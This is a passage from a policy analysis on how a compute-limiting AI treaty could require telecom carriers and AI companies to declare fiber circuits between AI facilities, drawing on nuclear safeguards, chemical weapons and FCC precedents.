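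A circuit would count as large if it raised the combined lit capacity between two AI facilities above 1 Tbit/s, the figure suggested earlier for setting the treaty body's priorities. Any further increase would need a new notice. The AI facility would have to give these notices, since a carrier may not know about the other circuits. The carrier would give its own notice for any single circuit above 1 Tbit/s, and would also have to give notice before handing over dark fiber between two AI facilities.

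The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to notify the technical body before moving AI chips and get its approval. Requiring approval for circuits seems excessive, because most will carry ordinary cloud traffic. Thirty days' notice should rarely delay anyone, because ordering and installing a long-distance circuit usually takes longer than that. The draft lets states report emergency chip transfers afterward, and carriers need to be able to do the same for replacement circuits when a digger cuts a cable.

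Companies with no circuits to AI facilities would file a nil return. An officer would sign it, so a carrier that left out a circuit would be making a false statement. The FCC allows one hour for the registration form that accompanies its capacity report, and a nil return would take about as long. At $100 an hour, 1,000 companies would spend a total of $100,000 a year.

### A 300 km link in Ruritania

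Suppose Ruritania, the IAEA's imaginary country, has joined a compute agreement. Nimbus, a cloud company, runs two AI facilities there, registered as A-12 and A-27, which are 300 km apart. The state railway owns a cable along its track that covers 290 km of the route. Interline, a carrier, has a 20-year right to four fiber pairs in that cable and owns the 6 km and 4 km cables that connect the stations to the facilities. Interline leases two complete pairs to Nimbus as dark fiber. Nimbus installs the equipment and lights one pair with four 800 Gbit/s channels.

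| Field | Railway | Interline | Nimbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| End points | North station and South station | A-12 and A-27 | A-12 and A-27 |
| Fiber pairs | 4, use unknown | 2, at least one in use | 1 lit, 1 unlit |
| Lit capacity | Unknown | Unknown | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| Greatest capacity | 204.8 Tbit/s | 102.4 Tbit/s | 102.4 Tbit/s |
| Fiber owner | Railway | Railway, 290 km; Interline, 10 km | Leased from Interline |
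| Holder of the right of use | Interline | Interline | Interline |
| Equipment operator | Unknown | Nimbus | Nimbus |
| Final customer | Unknown | Nimbus | Nimbus |
| Start and end dates | 2024 to 2044 | 1 June 2027 to 31 May 2032 | In use from 15 July 2027 |
| Planned upgrades | None known | None known | 12 more channels in 2028, for a total of 12.8 Tbit/s |

The railway files because Interline has passed on the two register numbers, but the railway's form describes only a cable between two stations. Interline can name both facilities. It also knows that Nimbus has amplifiers in two of its huts, so at least one pair must be in use. Only Nimbus can report the 3.2 Tbit/s, which is twice what synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model needed in the earlier example.

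The authority combines the three forms into one route with segments of 6, 290 and 4 km. This might be entry 57 of the state's declaration 4, and any later entry about the link would cite it as 4-57, in the IAEA's style.

The treaty body would hear about the link well before the annual declaration. Interline must give notice by 2 May 2027, 30 days before it hands over the fiber, and Nimbus by 15 June, 30 days before it switches on the equipment. If only annual reports were required, the state wouldn't have to declare the link until 15 May 2028, ten months after Nimbus began using it.

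The upgrade in 2028 would be harder to detect. Nimbus would owe another notice, but if it sent none, neither the railway nor Interline would see a change, because the number of pairs would stay the same. The equipment maker would have a record of 24 more transponders, one for each end of the 12 new channels. If Nimbus had them delivered to a warehouse in another town, even that record wouldn't identify the link.

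## How would the duty bind private and state-owned carriers?

A treaty binds the states that join it, not their companies. Interline, the carrier in the Ruritanian example, would not be a party to the compute agreement, so the treaty body could not fine or sue it. Ruritania would need a domestic law requiring Interline to report to the national authority. If Interline still filed nothing, the treaty body would have to take the matter up with Ruritania.

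The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, makes this step an explicit duty. Under Article VII, reprinted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each state must pass penal laws that bar people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It must also set up a national authority as its point of contact and tell the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), what laws and other measures it has adopted. According to the OPCW, the penalties may be criminal or administrative, so a state could rely on a regulator's fines.

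Many states were slow to pass the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. In July 2012, 15 years after the convention took effect, the OPCW found that 141 members (75 percent) had reported on their laws, but only 88 (47 percent) had laws covering all the key areas. Some of the others may have had no chemical industry to regulate. A compute agreement would likewise need good laws mainly in countries with AI facilities or fiber routes leading to them, so an average across all members would be a poor measure of how well it worked.

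The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and nearly every country belongs to it. Article 6 of its constitution treats state-run and private operators separately. Governments must follow the ITU's rules in the services they run themselves and take "the necessary steps" to impose them on the operators they authorize.

A compute agreement could copy that structure but would need a broader scope. Article 6 covers only operators that provide international services or could cause radio interference abroad, and Microsoft's fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta does neither. Article 6 also leaves out any company that needs no authorization to run its own fiber. A compute agreement would have to require each state to impose the duty on anyone who owns, controls or operates a circuit that ends at an AI facility.

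### Reporting laws in the United States and Britain

The United States carries out its Additional Protocol through a 2006 statute and 2008 regulations. The *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations require companies to report listed nuclear activities to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The owner, operator or a senior manager of each location is responsible for filing. The government combines these reports with those other agencies collect and sends them to the IAEA, except for anything it withholds on security grounds.

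| Event | Company's deadline |
|---|---|
| Yearly report, or a statement that nothing has changed | 31 January |
| The company finds an error or omission in its last report | 30 days after finding it |
| The bureau asks for information to check compliance | 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more |
| The IAEA wants a reported item clarified | 15 days after the bureau passes on the question |
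| The company buys or sells a reportable location | 30 days after the change |

The rule on sales would be useful for fiber, which often changes owners. A buyer that reports for the whole year must also obtain the seller's records for that year. A company that is unsure whether it has to report can ask the bureau, which answers within 10 business days if it has the facts it needs. Carriers could use the same service when they are unsure whether a building belongs to an AI facility.

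The 31 January deadline still applies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*. It gives the government three and a half months before the national declaration is due on 15 May, and officials need some of that time for the security review. The 31 March deadline proposed above for circuits leaves only six weeks, which would probably be too short if defense officials had to review thousands of entries. A country that wants such a review should therefore set an earlier deadline for its companies.

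In Britain, by contrast, the government demands information from a person or company by notice under the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000*, and the duty to answer overrides obligations of secrecy. The official commentary, *Information and records for purposes of the Additional Protocol*, adds that a notice can set the form and timing of the answer. But the government may demand only information that it has reasonable cause to believe the protocol covers.

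Notices work only if the government knows whom to ask, so the Act also allows regulations that require people of a specified kind to identify themselves to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. A similar rule would help with fiber, because a national authority can easily list the large carriers but may not know that a water company or a railway has leased out spare strands.

### Penalties for not filing

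The U.S. Code, under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, makes it unlawful to "willfully" fail to submit a required report or keep a required record. The statute caps the civil penalty at $25,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to $39,106 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). A court can also order the company to file, and those responsible can go to prison for up to five years.

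The fine is trivial for a large AI company, since it is roughly the price of one H100 chip. The statute counts each day of obstructing an inspection as a separate violation, but it has no such rule for a missing report. If it did, the fine for hiding a circuit for 300 days could reach $11.7 million. That is probably more than a carrier would earn from leasing one wavelength for the same period, but it is small compared with the cost of a large training run. The law could therefore set different penalties for carriers and AI companies. A daily fine should be enough for carriers, which gain little from hiding a customer's circuit. The maximum for AI companies would have to be a share of their worldwide revenue.

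The word "willfully" is also a problem because a carrier that never compared its customers' addresses with the register could argue that it had overlooked a circuit by accident. The British standard is stricter. Failing to comply with a notice is an offense unless the company has a reasonable excuse, and when the court considers the excuse, it must take into account any failure to keep the records needed to answer. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) describe another offense, knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements. A law on circuits should follow the British model on both points.

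Companies may worry that a prosecution would expose their networks. Under the eCFR's *Enforcement* (2008), hearings on nuclear reporting violations are closed unless the judge finds good cause to open them. The government must first send the company a letter offering a chance to settle.

### License conditions

Telecom regulators could impose the duty on licensed carriers without a new statute if existing law lets them add license conditions. The regulator would add a paragraph to each license requiring the holder to declare its circuits to the national authority by a fixed date and keep the supporting records. It could use its existing staff, forms and fines. It could also threaten to withdraw the license, although a government is unlikely to shut down a carrier with millions of customers for failing to file a declaration.

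The main attraction of license conditions is speed. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, but companies didn't have to send their first reports under the new rules until 1 December 2008. Britain signed in September 1998 and passed its law in May 2000, and the law took effect in 2004. The delay didn't put the United States in breach, because its protocol could enter into force only after the country had completed its legal preparations, but the IAEA received no declaration under the protocol in the meantime. A ten-year wait would be too long for a compute agreement, and license conditions might cover the largest carriers while legislatures worked on the rest.

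Some regulators lack the power to impose the declaration duty. The European Electronic Communications Code contains a closed list of the conditions that governments may attach to a telecom company's general authorization, and reporting circuits for an AI treaty isn't on it. The European Union would have to amend the list or pass a separate law.

A license condition also can't reach a company without a license, such as a cloud company that carries only its own traffic or an electric utility that leases out dark fiber. A statute can reach these companies by attaching the duty to the circuit instead of the company's legal status. The American nuclear rules combine the two approaches. Companies under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and nuclear materials, report under that agency's rules, while almost everyone else reports under the Commerce Department's rules, using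 the same forms. For circuits, the telecom regulator could similarly collect reports from licensed carriers while another office collects them from everyone else, using a single form.

### Full and partial state ownership

The Chinese state owns the parent groups of the country's three main national carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, although their listed subsidiaries also have private shareholders. In Europe, governments more often hold part of a carrier. At the end of 2024, Norway owned about 54 percent of Telenor and Switzerland 51 percent of Swisscom. Germany owned about 28 percent of Deutsche Telekom, directly and through its development bank, and France held about 23 percent of Orange in a similar way.

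These percentages are a poor guide to what a government can order a carrier to do. Under German company law, the management board of a listed company runs it on its own responsibility, so the German state can't use its 28 percent stake to order Deutsche Telekom to submit its circuit records. Germany would need a law that applied equally to carriers it had no stake in. Even a state that fully owns its carrier would benefit from a written law, because the law would specify what the carrier's staff had to report and let the treaty body see what the state had asked for.

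Governments also own fiber in countries without a national carrier. Some American cities run their own fiber networks, and the Bonneville Power Administration, part of the US Energy Department, has leased out spare strands along its power lines in the Pacific Northwest. The American nuclear rules define a "person" to include US states, local governments and foreign government bodies located in the country. A circuit law with the same definition would require city networks to report.

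The duty might not cover the Bonneville Power Administration, which is part of the Energy Department. The Commerce Department's nuclear rules don't apply to locations of the Energy, Defense and State Departments or the CIA. If a law on circuits copied those exemptions, the Energy Department would need its own rules for Bonneville's commercial leases.

In countries with a British legal tradition, a statute may not bind the state unless its text makes this clear. Canada's chemical weapons law, *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development*, has a section headed "Binding on Her Majesty". A law on circuits would need a similar section if government bodies own any of the fiber.

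### When is a carrier's conduct the state's own?

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Three of the articles help determine when a company's act counts as an act of the state. The table shows how they would apply if the Ruritanian state railway left its 290 km cable out of its report.

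| Article | Test | Result for the railway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The body is an organ of the state | The omission is the state's act if the railway is a government department, but usually not if it is a separate company |
| 5 | The law gives the body governmental powers, and it was using them | Probably not the state's act, because leasing out fiber is ordinary business |
| 8 | The body acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | The omission is the state's act if a minister told the railway to leave the cable out |

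Ownership alone doesn't satisfy any of these tests. In its commentary, the commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company is exercising governmental authority or the state used its control to bring about the act in question. The International Court of Justice also requires the state to have effective control over the particular operation, which is a demanding standard. Outsiders would rarely have proof that a minister ordered the act.

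The treaty body wouldn't need that proof to show that a declaration was incomplete. Ruritania promised to declare every dedicated circuit at its AI facilities. If one is missing, Ruritania has broken its promise, whether the railway forgot the cable, hid it or followed orders. The breach is the government's own failure to file a complete declaration, so the treaty body doesn't have to attribute the railway's conduct to the government.

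A weaker duty would change this answer. If Ruritania had promised only to make "every reasonable effort" to report the cable, it could defend itself by pointing to its law, inspections and fines. The treaty's wording would then matter more than who owned the company.

Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explain in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that the Additional Protocol's duty to report nuclear research is firm only where the government controls the work. Applied to carriers, this rule would create a firm duty for China's state groups, a weaker one for AT&T, and long arguments about Telenor and Orange, which fall in between. The split suggested earlier, between leased wavelengths and dark fiber, avoids those arguments because it depends on what a filer can know, not on who owns the carrier.

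Attribution would still matter if the hidden link had helped an AI company exceed the cap. Other governments would want to know whether Ruritania had cheated or had only failed to control a company, and they would probably respond more harshly to cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this distinction less important by also forbidding each state to permit prohibited activities anywhere under its control. A compute agreement with such a clause could hold Ruritania responsible for a secret training run in a government building, even without proof of who ordered it.

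### The government as owner, regulator and suspect

State ownership could make the first declaration much easier to prepare. A government that owns the main carriers can give them a common format, order them to search their records, and replace managers who delay. It doesn't have to negotiate with hundreds of companies or wait for lawsuits to end. China's government could probably compile a list of leased wavelengths faster than the US government could, because American carriers range from AT&T to small rural cooperatives.

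State control also makes it easier to leave a circuit out. One government may own the carrier that files the report, appoint the officials who check it, and own or sponsor the AI facility whose activity the omission would hide. Two reports of one circuit would then be weaker evidence, since the government could dictate both. A fine would also achieve little when the state owns the whole carrier, because the money would only move from one public account to another.

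Private ownership doesn't guarantee honest declarations. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, released evidence that the company had diverted copies of internet traffic to a secret room in San Francisco for the US National Security Agency. AT&T was a private company with outside shareholders and auditors, but the arrangement had stayed secret for about three years. Private carriers have some reasons to resist an unlawful order, including the risk of lawsuits and the loss of customers. But a government that can force private companies to keep secrets may be able to hide a few circuits regardless of who owns the fiber.

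Several rules could reduce the conflict of interest. The national authority should not belong to the ministry that owns or manages the carriers. A named officer at each carrier should sign its report and be personally liable for false statements, because that penalty still deters when fines don't. The treaty body should be able to examine the carrier's original records during a visit instead of relying on the authority's summary. These rules would do most to expose carriers that hide circuits from their own government, but domestic law won't stop concealment that the government directs.

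The agreement would need a separate penalty for states that file late or not at all. Under the ITU's constitution, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal two years' dues, and regains it after paying off enough of them. A compute agreement could likewise suspend a state's vote when its declaration was more than a set number of months late. The rule would apply automatically, so other members wouldn't have to agree to punish an ally. Losing its vote might matter little to a powerful state that could get its way without voting.

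### Military and government networks

Unlike the model text, the American Additional Protocol lets the United States set the protocol aside wherever it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to places and information "associated with" them (Article 1.b). The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) describes how broadly the government meant to use this right. The United States alone decides what to exclude. It can leave a place out of its declaration, refuse a visit or forbid a particular test, such as environmental sampling at nuclear weapons plants.

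The exclusion also limits what inspectors can ask later. The United States told the IAEA that it expected the agency to consider only civil activities when judging whether a declaration was complete. An inspector who noticed a gap around a military site would therefore have little basis for asking about it.

Other countries could accept this because the United States was already a recognized nuclear-weapon state and had no treaty duty to accept inspections. It accepted them anyway to help the IAEA develop better methods and to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. A secret American weapons plant didn't violate that agreement, but a compute agreement would limit the United States itself, so an excluded circuit might be part of the violation inspectors were looking for.

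Reciprocity makes the problem worse, because if the United States could exclude circuits at its sole discretion, China would demand the same right. Neither could tell whether the other was protecting an army network or hiding a training run, and each might respond to the other's exclusions with more of its own. The phrase "associated with" could also cover a great deal. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, so a government could claim that almost any large cloud campus did some military work.

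Most members of the nuclear system have no such exclusion. Kerr and Nikitin write that both the older safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol permit the IAEA to visit military facilities for safeguards work. The protocol protects secrets there by limiting what inspectors see. The United States' arrangement with the IAEA for such visits lists measures such as removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. In a fiber room, the host could cover customers' names and switch off the screens while inspectors counted the strands in use.

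A compute agreement could also offer much narrower exclusions than the American one. Suppose Ruritania's army leases a fiber pair that runs from AI facility A-12 to one of its bases.

| Option | What the treaty body would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing | Nobody would notice a second chip hall at the base |
| National total | Ruritania has withheld six circuits this year | The total wouldn't show which AI facilities they serve |
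| One end only | A-12 has one fiber pair to an undisclosed government site | The undisclosed site could hold AI chips |
| Existence without use | Both end points and the number of pairs, but not the data rate or purpose | Reveals that the base has a link to A-12 |

The best default seems to be to declare that a circuit exists without saying what it carries. The treaty body mainly needs to know which sites could be used together to train a model, while the military's most sensitive secrets are usually in the traffic. If both ends already have numbers in the chip register, naming the circuit reveals no secret address, so the treaty should allow a state to withhold only the data rate and the use. A state could leave one end undeclared only if that end's location was secret. The treaty might limit the number of such entries and let inspectors at the declared end check how many fibre strands lead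 to the undisclosed site.

This approach would break with nuclear practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a British principle that inspectors could visit any location where the country declared activities. The United States likewise planned to declare only unclassified activities that it could open enough for the IAEA to check. That makes each entry easier to verify but encourages governments to leave out anything they can't open. For military circuits, a declaration that inspectors can check at only one end is more useful than no declaration.

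Article 48 of the ITU's constitution leaves states free to run military radio installations as they wish, but installations that carry public communications must generally follow the ordinary rules. The article doesn't mention fiber, but a compute agreement could extend the idea by requiring a full declaration for any military circuit that also carried a commercial AI company's traffic. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duty by renting capacity on an army network.

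None of these options would work if the state could leave military AI facilities out of the chip register. A circuit between two unregistered facilities would fall outside the duty, and a circuit from a registered facility to an unregistered one would appear to end at an ordinary government building. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how to treat military chips before settling the rules for military fiber.

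## How would the duty reach foreign operators?

A carrier in one country may have owners in another, cables in a third and records in a fourth. A compute agreement has to settle which state must declare each of the carrier's circuits and whether that state can compel anyone to supply the information needed for the declaration.

States make rules on two main grounds. Territorial jurisdiction covers everyone and everything inside a state's borders, whoever owns it. Nationality jurisdiction covers the state's citizens and the companies registered there, wherever they act. A state's power to enforce its rules is narrower. Ruritania may order Interline to report on a cable abroad, but its officials can't enter an equipment room there unless the other government agrees.

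The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on both grounds. Each member must pass the laws for its own territory described earlier and extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. The duty concerning nationals covers only human beings, so it applies to an engineer who makes nerve gas in another country but not to the engineer's employer. The convention also requires declarations on industry only for places under a member's own jurisdiction or control. It is therefore a good precedent for punishing people abroad but a weak one for making a carrier report on its foreign network. A compute agreement would have to state that the reporting duty covers companies' operations abroad.

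### A foreign-owned carrier in a state party

If a foreign group buys Interline, Ruritania must still declare the link between A-12 and A-27, and the new owner's home country has nothing to declare. Ruritania keeps its territorial power over the fiber, the amplifier huts and the staff.

The duty would be hard to enforce if the group kept Interline's contracts on servers at its headquarters and ran the equipment remotely from there. Ruritania's law should therefore require every carrier that serves an AI facility to keep a copy of its circuit records in the country and name a local officer to sign the report.

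A foreign group with few local assets might ignore a fine, but losing its right to operate would be harder to ignore. The United States has revoked that right for Chinese carriers. *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), a federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit, describes the first case. China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, held authorizations to carry domestic and international traffic. In April 2020 several government departments asked the FCC to cancel them, and it did so in an order dated 2 November 2021.

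The FCC gave two grounds for its order. It found that the Chinese government could control China Telecom Americas and use it to intercept or misroute American traffic. It also found that the company had broken written promises made in 2007, on which its international authorizations depended. The company had not taken all practicable steps to protect US records from unauthorized access, and it had not told the government about two applications it made to the FCC. The court upheld the order on 20 December 2022 and held that the broken promises alone were enough to justify it.

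The FCC voted unanimously in January 2022 to revoke China Unicom Americas' authorizations, as Perkins Coie's *FCC Revokes Chinese Telecom’s US Authorizations* reports. According to the Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the FCC found that the company had failed to dispel security concerns about its Chinese government ownership. The court rejected the company's challenge on 24 December 2024, with one of the three judges dissenting.

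The China Telecom ruling is useful for a declaration duty because part of the breach was a failure to notify. A government could make circuit reports a condition of a foreign carrier's license and cancel the license if the carrier didn't file. But the FCC took 19 months to act on the departments' request, far longer than a large training run takes. Ordering the carrier to disconnect one undeclared circuit would be faster and more proportionate than canceling its license.

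The threat also depends on how open the market is. A carrier with customers across the United States has a lot to lose there. China admits foreign carriers only in limited roles, so it has less to take away from them.

### Lost records

Excluding a carrier also removes a source of records. The authorizations that the FCC canceled cover only common carriers, not most internet-based services. Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that China Telecom Americas still connects more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries. TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* reports that the company's website lists eight US points of presence, the sites where it links to other networks.

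After the revocations, the FCC no longer knew how much the companies were doing in the United States. In March 2025 it opened an investigation into firms on its Covered List, which names equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Carr Announces Sweeping New Investigation into CCP-Aligned Entities* reports that the agency sent letters of inquiry and at least one subpoena to find out what those firms still did in the country, some of which a licensed carrier would have had to report anyway.

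The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal adopted in April, notes that the revocation orders also left in place the domestic authority of the companies' affiliates and subsidiaries. A reporting duty attached to the circuit, as suggested earlier, would continue after a license ends. A carrier leaving the market should file a final report and hand over copies of its circuit records.

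### Rules on cable equipment

The FCC's 2025 order on submarine cables goes further than canceling individual licenses by creating a presumption that a company under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" doesn't qualify for a cable license. The FCC also presumes that it should reject any new cable landing in a foreign adversary country. License holders may not sign or extend an IRU or lease that would let such a company install, own or manage the terminal equipment on a cable that lands in the United States. Foreign adversaries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the rule covers any company headquartered in one of them. An owner with as little as 10 percent of a company can also bring it under the rule if the stake carries power over important decisions.

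Existing license holders with such ties can keep their licenses, but they must file a yearly report on themselves, the cable's ownership and its operations. This is a better model for a compute agreement than exclusion because it requires more information from the companies that cause the most concern. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026) put the yearly report into force on 8 July 2026. The revised capacity report took effect the same day, so its entries on fiber pairs and terminal equipment, which were still awaiting approval in April, are now required.

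In its June 2026 order on terminal equipment, the FCC excluded companies under foreign-adversary control from the blanket license, as Mondaq's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment On Additional Measures* explains. An operator must also file a yearly foreign-adversary report if, for example, someone operates its equipment from a foreign-adversary country. The order took effect on 25 September, except for the delayed sections. The declaration form for AI circuits could likewise ask which country the equipment is operated from, so that inspectors know where the equipment logs are likely to be.

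### A state party's carrier abroad

Suppose Interline now builds a link between two AI facilities in Arcadia, an invented neighbor. If Arcadia has joined the agreement, it declares the link, because it has power over the buildings and the cable. Ruritania needn't declare it too. If it did, the treaty body might count the link twice.

If Arcadia hasn't joined, only Ruritania can require a report, and only on the basis of Interline's nationality. Arcadia's AI facilities would not be in the chip register, so Interline would have no list of addresses to check against. It could report its dedicated circuits between data centers in Arcadia and leave the treaty body to work out which data centers hold AI chips.

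The *Additional Protocol* (1999) for EU members without nuclear weapons requires a state to report nuclear fuel-cycle research that it funds or controls "anywhere". A weaker duty for private research covers only work on the state's own territory. If the compute agreement applied the same rule to circuits, China would have to report its state-owned carriers' links abroad, but the United States would not have to report Microsoft's. That would be hard to negotiate and would miss much of the private fiber that matters. A rule covering every company headquartered in a state party would be fairer.

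Companies usually work abroad through local subsidiaries, which have the nationality of the country where they are registered. Ruritania could still order a Ruritanian company's subsidiary in Arcadia to report, but other governments often resent such orders. The United States applies its Cuba sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and in 1996 the European Union responded by forbidding European companies to comply. Ruritania would cause less friction by ordering the parent company, which is on its soil, to report what it knows or can find out from the subsidiary. This still wouldn't work if Arcadia's law stopped the subsidiary from telling its parent.

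### A circuit between two parties

When a circuit crosses a border between two members, both should declare it, because each controls one end. Suppose a fiber pair runs from A-12 in Ruritania to facility B-5 in Arcadia, which has now joined the agreement. If each state reported only the part in its own territory, the treaty body would receive declarations for two separate cables that end at the same border post. Each declaration should therefore give the register numbers of both facilities, with the local segments listed underneath.

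A country that the cable only crosses hosts no AI facility on the link, but its carriers know who leases the strands. A member country in this position should file an entry for its own segment under the same two numbers. Most of an undersea cable lies outside any country's waters, so the duty would apply to the landing stations and the equipment inside them.

European states would also have to decide how much a regional body should report. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, faced this question when its members accepted the Additional Protocol. Euratom already kept accounts of nuclear material for its members, while their governments knew more about factories and research. The protocol largely divides the reporting the same way.

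| Who reports to the IAEA | What they report |
|---|---|
| Each state | Nuclear research, the manufacturing activities in Annex I, exports of listed equipment, ten-year plans |
| Euratom | Uranium mines, large stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel, nuclear material exempt from ordinary safeguards |
| Both | The buildings on each nuclear site, certain waste |

The protocol's main text requires reports of exports that leave the Community, and an annex adds transfers between members. Euratom reports transfers of raw uranium and thorium, and each state reports transfers of equipment. A compute agreement needs the same addition. Otherwise the European Union might claim that a circuit from Frankfurt to Paris is internal and therefore exempt, even though it could connect two sites that are each just under the cap.

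A member can also ask the European Commission to do some of its tasks if it informs the other parties in a side letter. The letter doesn't change who is legally responsible. For circuits, national authorities could collect carriers' reports while the Commission pieced together the routes that cross borders inside the Union. A small country with two AI facilities might prefer to hand the whole job to the Commission.

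Shared duties can leave gaps, though. Several deadlines in the EU protocol apply to "each State or the Community, or both, as appropriate", so a state and the Community might each assume that the other had filed. For circuits, the agreement should name one body responsible for each field on the form. It should also avoid the protocol's rule on entry into force, under which no party was bound until the IAEA had heard from Euratom and all 13 states. They signed in September 1998, but the protocol didn't take effect until April 2004. It did allow members to apply it provisionally in the meantime, and a similar provision for circuits could bring in the willing countries first.

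### A circuit that leaves the agreement

If B-5 were in a country that had refused to join, Ruritania alone would have to declare the circuit. It could inspect A-12 and the cable up to the border, but it would have no power to find out what was in B-5. Connecting to a site in such a country may be the most attractive way for a company to exceed the cap, because no register would list the chips there.

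If both ends are in Ruritania and only the carrier's headquarters lie outside the agreement, Ruritania has full territorial power. But it lacks help from the carrier's home government, which has promised nothing and might tell the company not to answer. The local copy of the records would be most valuable in this situation.

For circuits that leave the agreement, member states could use three tools.

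| Tool | What a member does | What the treaty body gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty at the near end | Makes the AI facility and its carrier report the far address and user | A record that the link exists | Nobody can verify the far end |
| Condition on connecting | Allows the circuit only if the operator at the far end agrees to report | Information from outside the agreement | The operator may refuse or lie |
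| Trade limit | Restricts circuits and capacity for countries outside | Fewer hidden links, and pressure to join | High cost and possible retaliation |

A duty at the near end is the easiest to enforce, but carriers would probably object to investigating the companies they connect with. In 2026 the FCC asked whether to ban links to any carrier under foreign-adversary control. NCTA, which represents the American cable industry, replied that carriers would need "significant time and effort" to check who controlled each partner, Broadband Breakfast reports. A compute agreement could avoid most of this work by placing the duty on the AI facility, because a company that trains a model across two sites knows what is at both. The carrier would report only the address where its own service ends and the name of the next carrier.

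The FCC's April 2026 proposal would go further and could bar American carriers from connecting to companies on the Covered List unless those companies have applied for and received authorization (FCC, 2026). The ban could extend to data centers and points of presence that the listed companies run, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026).

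CTIA, the American wireless association, warned that a broad ban on indirect connections could end up "walling us off from parts of the world". China Unicom's US subsidiary made a similar argument, claiming that Chinese-funded carriers are the primary gateways for traffic between China and the United States, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections to proposed FCC interconnection* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Both organizations have a commercial interest, but the risk is real if the rule covers ordinary internet traffic. A condition for AI circuits could be much narrower, applying only to dedicated circuits that end at an AI facility, so email, phone calls and web traffic would continue as before. The carrier at the far end would have to give the final address, keep its records and answer questions. If it refused, the customer could look for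 another carrier.

Trade limits are the harshest of the three tools. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by risk. Members may never send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, to a country outside the convention. Members have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders since April 2000, three years after the convention took effect. They may still export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts, if the importing government certifies the end use, names the end user and promises not to pass the chemicals on. These limits gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their own governments to join.

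A compute agreement could copy the tiers. Members might ban links above 1 Tbit/s, and all dark fiber, between their AI facilities and data centers in non-member countries. For smaller circuits, they could require a certificate from the non-member government stating who uses the far end and how many AI chips are there. A certificate for a chemical shipment covers a fixed amount, but a circuit stays in use and its capacity can grow, so its certificate would have to expire after a year. Even then, a government that stayed out in order to build larger AI systems would have a strong incentive to certify falsely.

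How much trade limits would hurt members depends on which countries stay outside the agreement. If a few small countries refuse to join, banning large circuits to them would mainly hurt those countries. If a major AI power refuses, members would lose much more, and that country could still train large models at home without any link to members. The near-end duty makes sense in either case. Members could add the condition on connecting for large circuits and reserve bans for countries where inspectors have found evidence of a hidden site or whose certificates prove false.

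### Would trade law allow it?

Foreign governments will probably call some of these measures discriminatory. After the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to cut Chinese carriers' direct access to US phone numbers, China's commerce ministry accused it of violating "the principles of non-discrimination and fair competition", as The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026) reports.

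The main trade rules on telecom services are in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member must generally treat service companies from all other members equally well. In the sectors it has promised to open, it must also treat foreign companies as well as its own, subject to any limits it has listed. A duty on every carrier with a circuit at an AI facility, whatever the carrier's nationality, should meet both requirements, while a duty on foreign carriers alone would probably breach at least one.

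The agreement's telecom annex gives foreign service companies the right to use public networks and leased circuits on reasonable terms. Governments may attach conditions, including notification and registration, but only if they are necessary for one of a few purposes, such as protecting the technical integrity of the network. Checking compliance with an AI treaty isn't one of those purposes. Fining those who don't file a required report is therefore safer than cutting off unreported circuits.

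Measures aimed at countries outside the compute agreement would be harder to defend, because they treat some WTO members worse than others. A security exception in the GATS lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to services that supply the military or to nuclear materials, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". Artificial intelligence isn't on the list, so a government would probably have to argue that an emergency existed.

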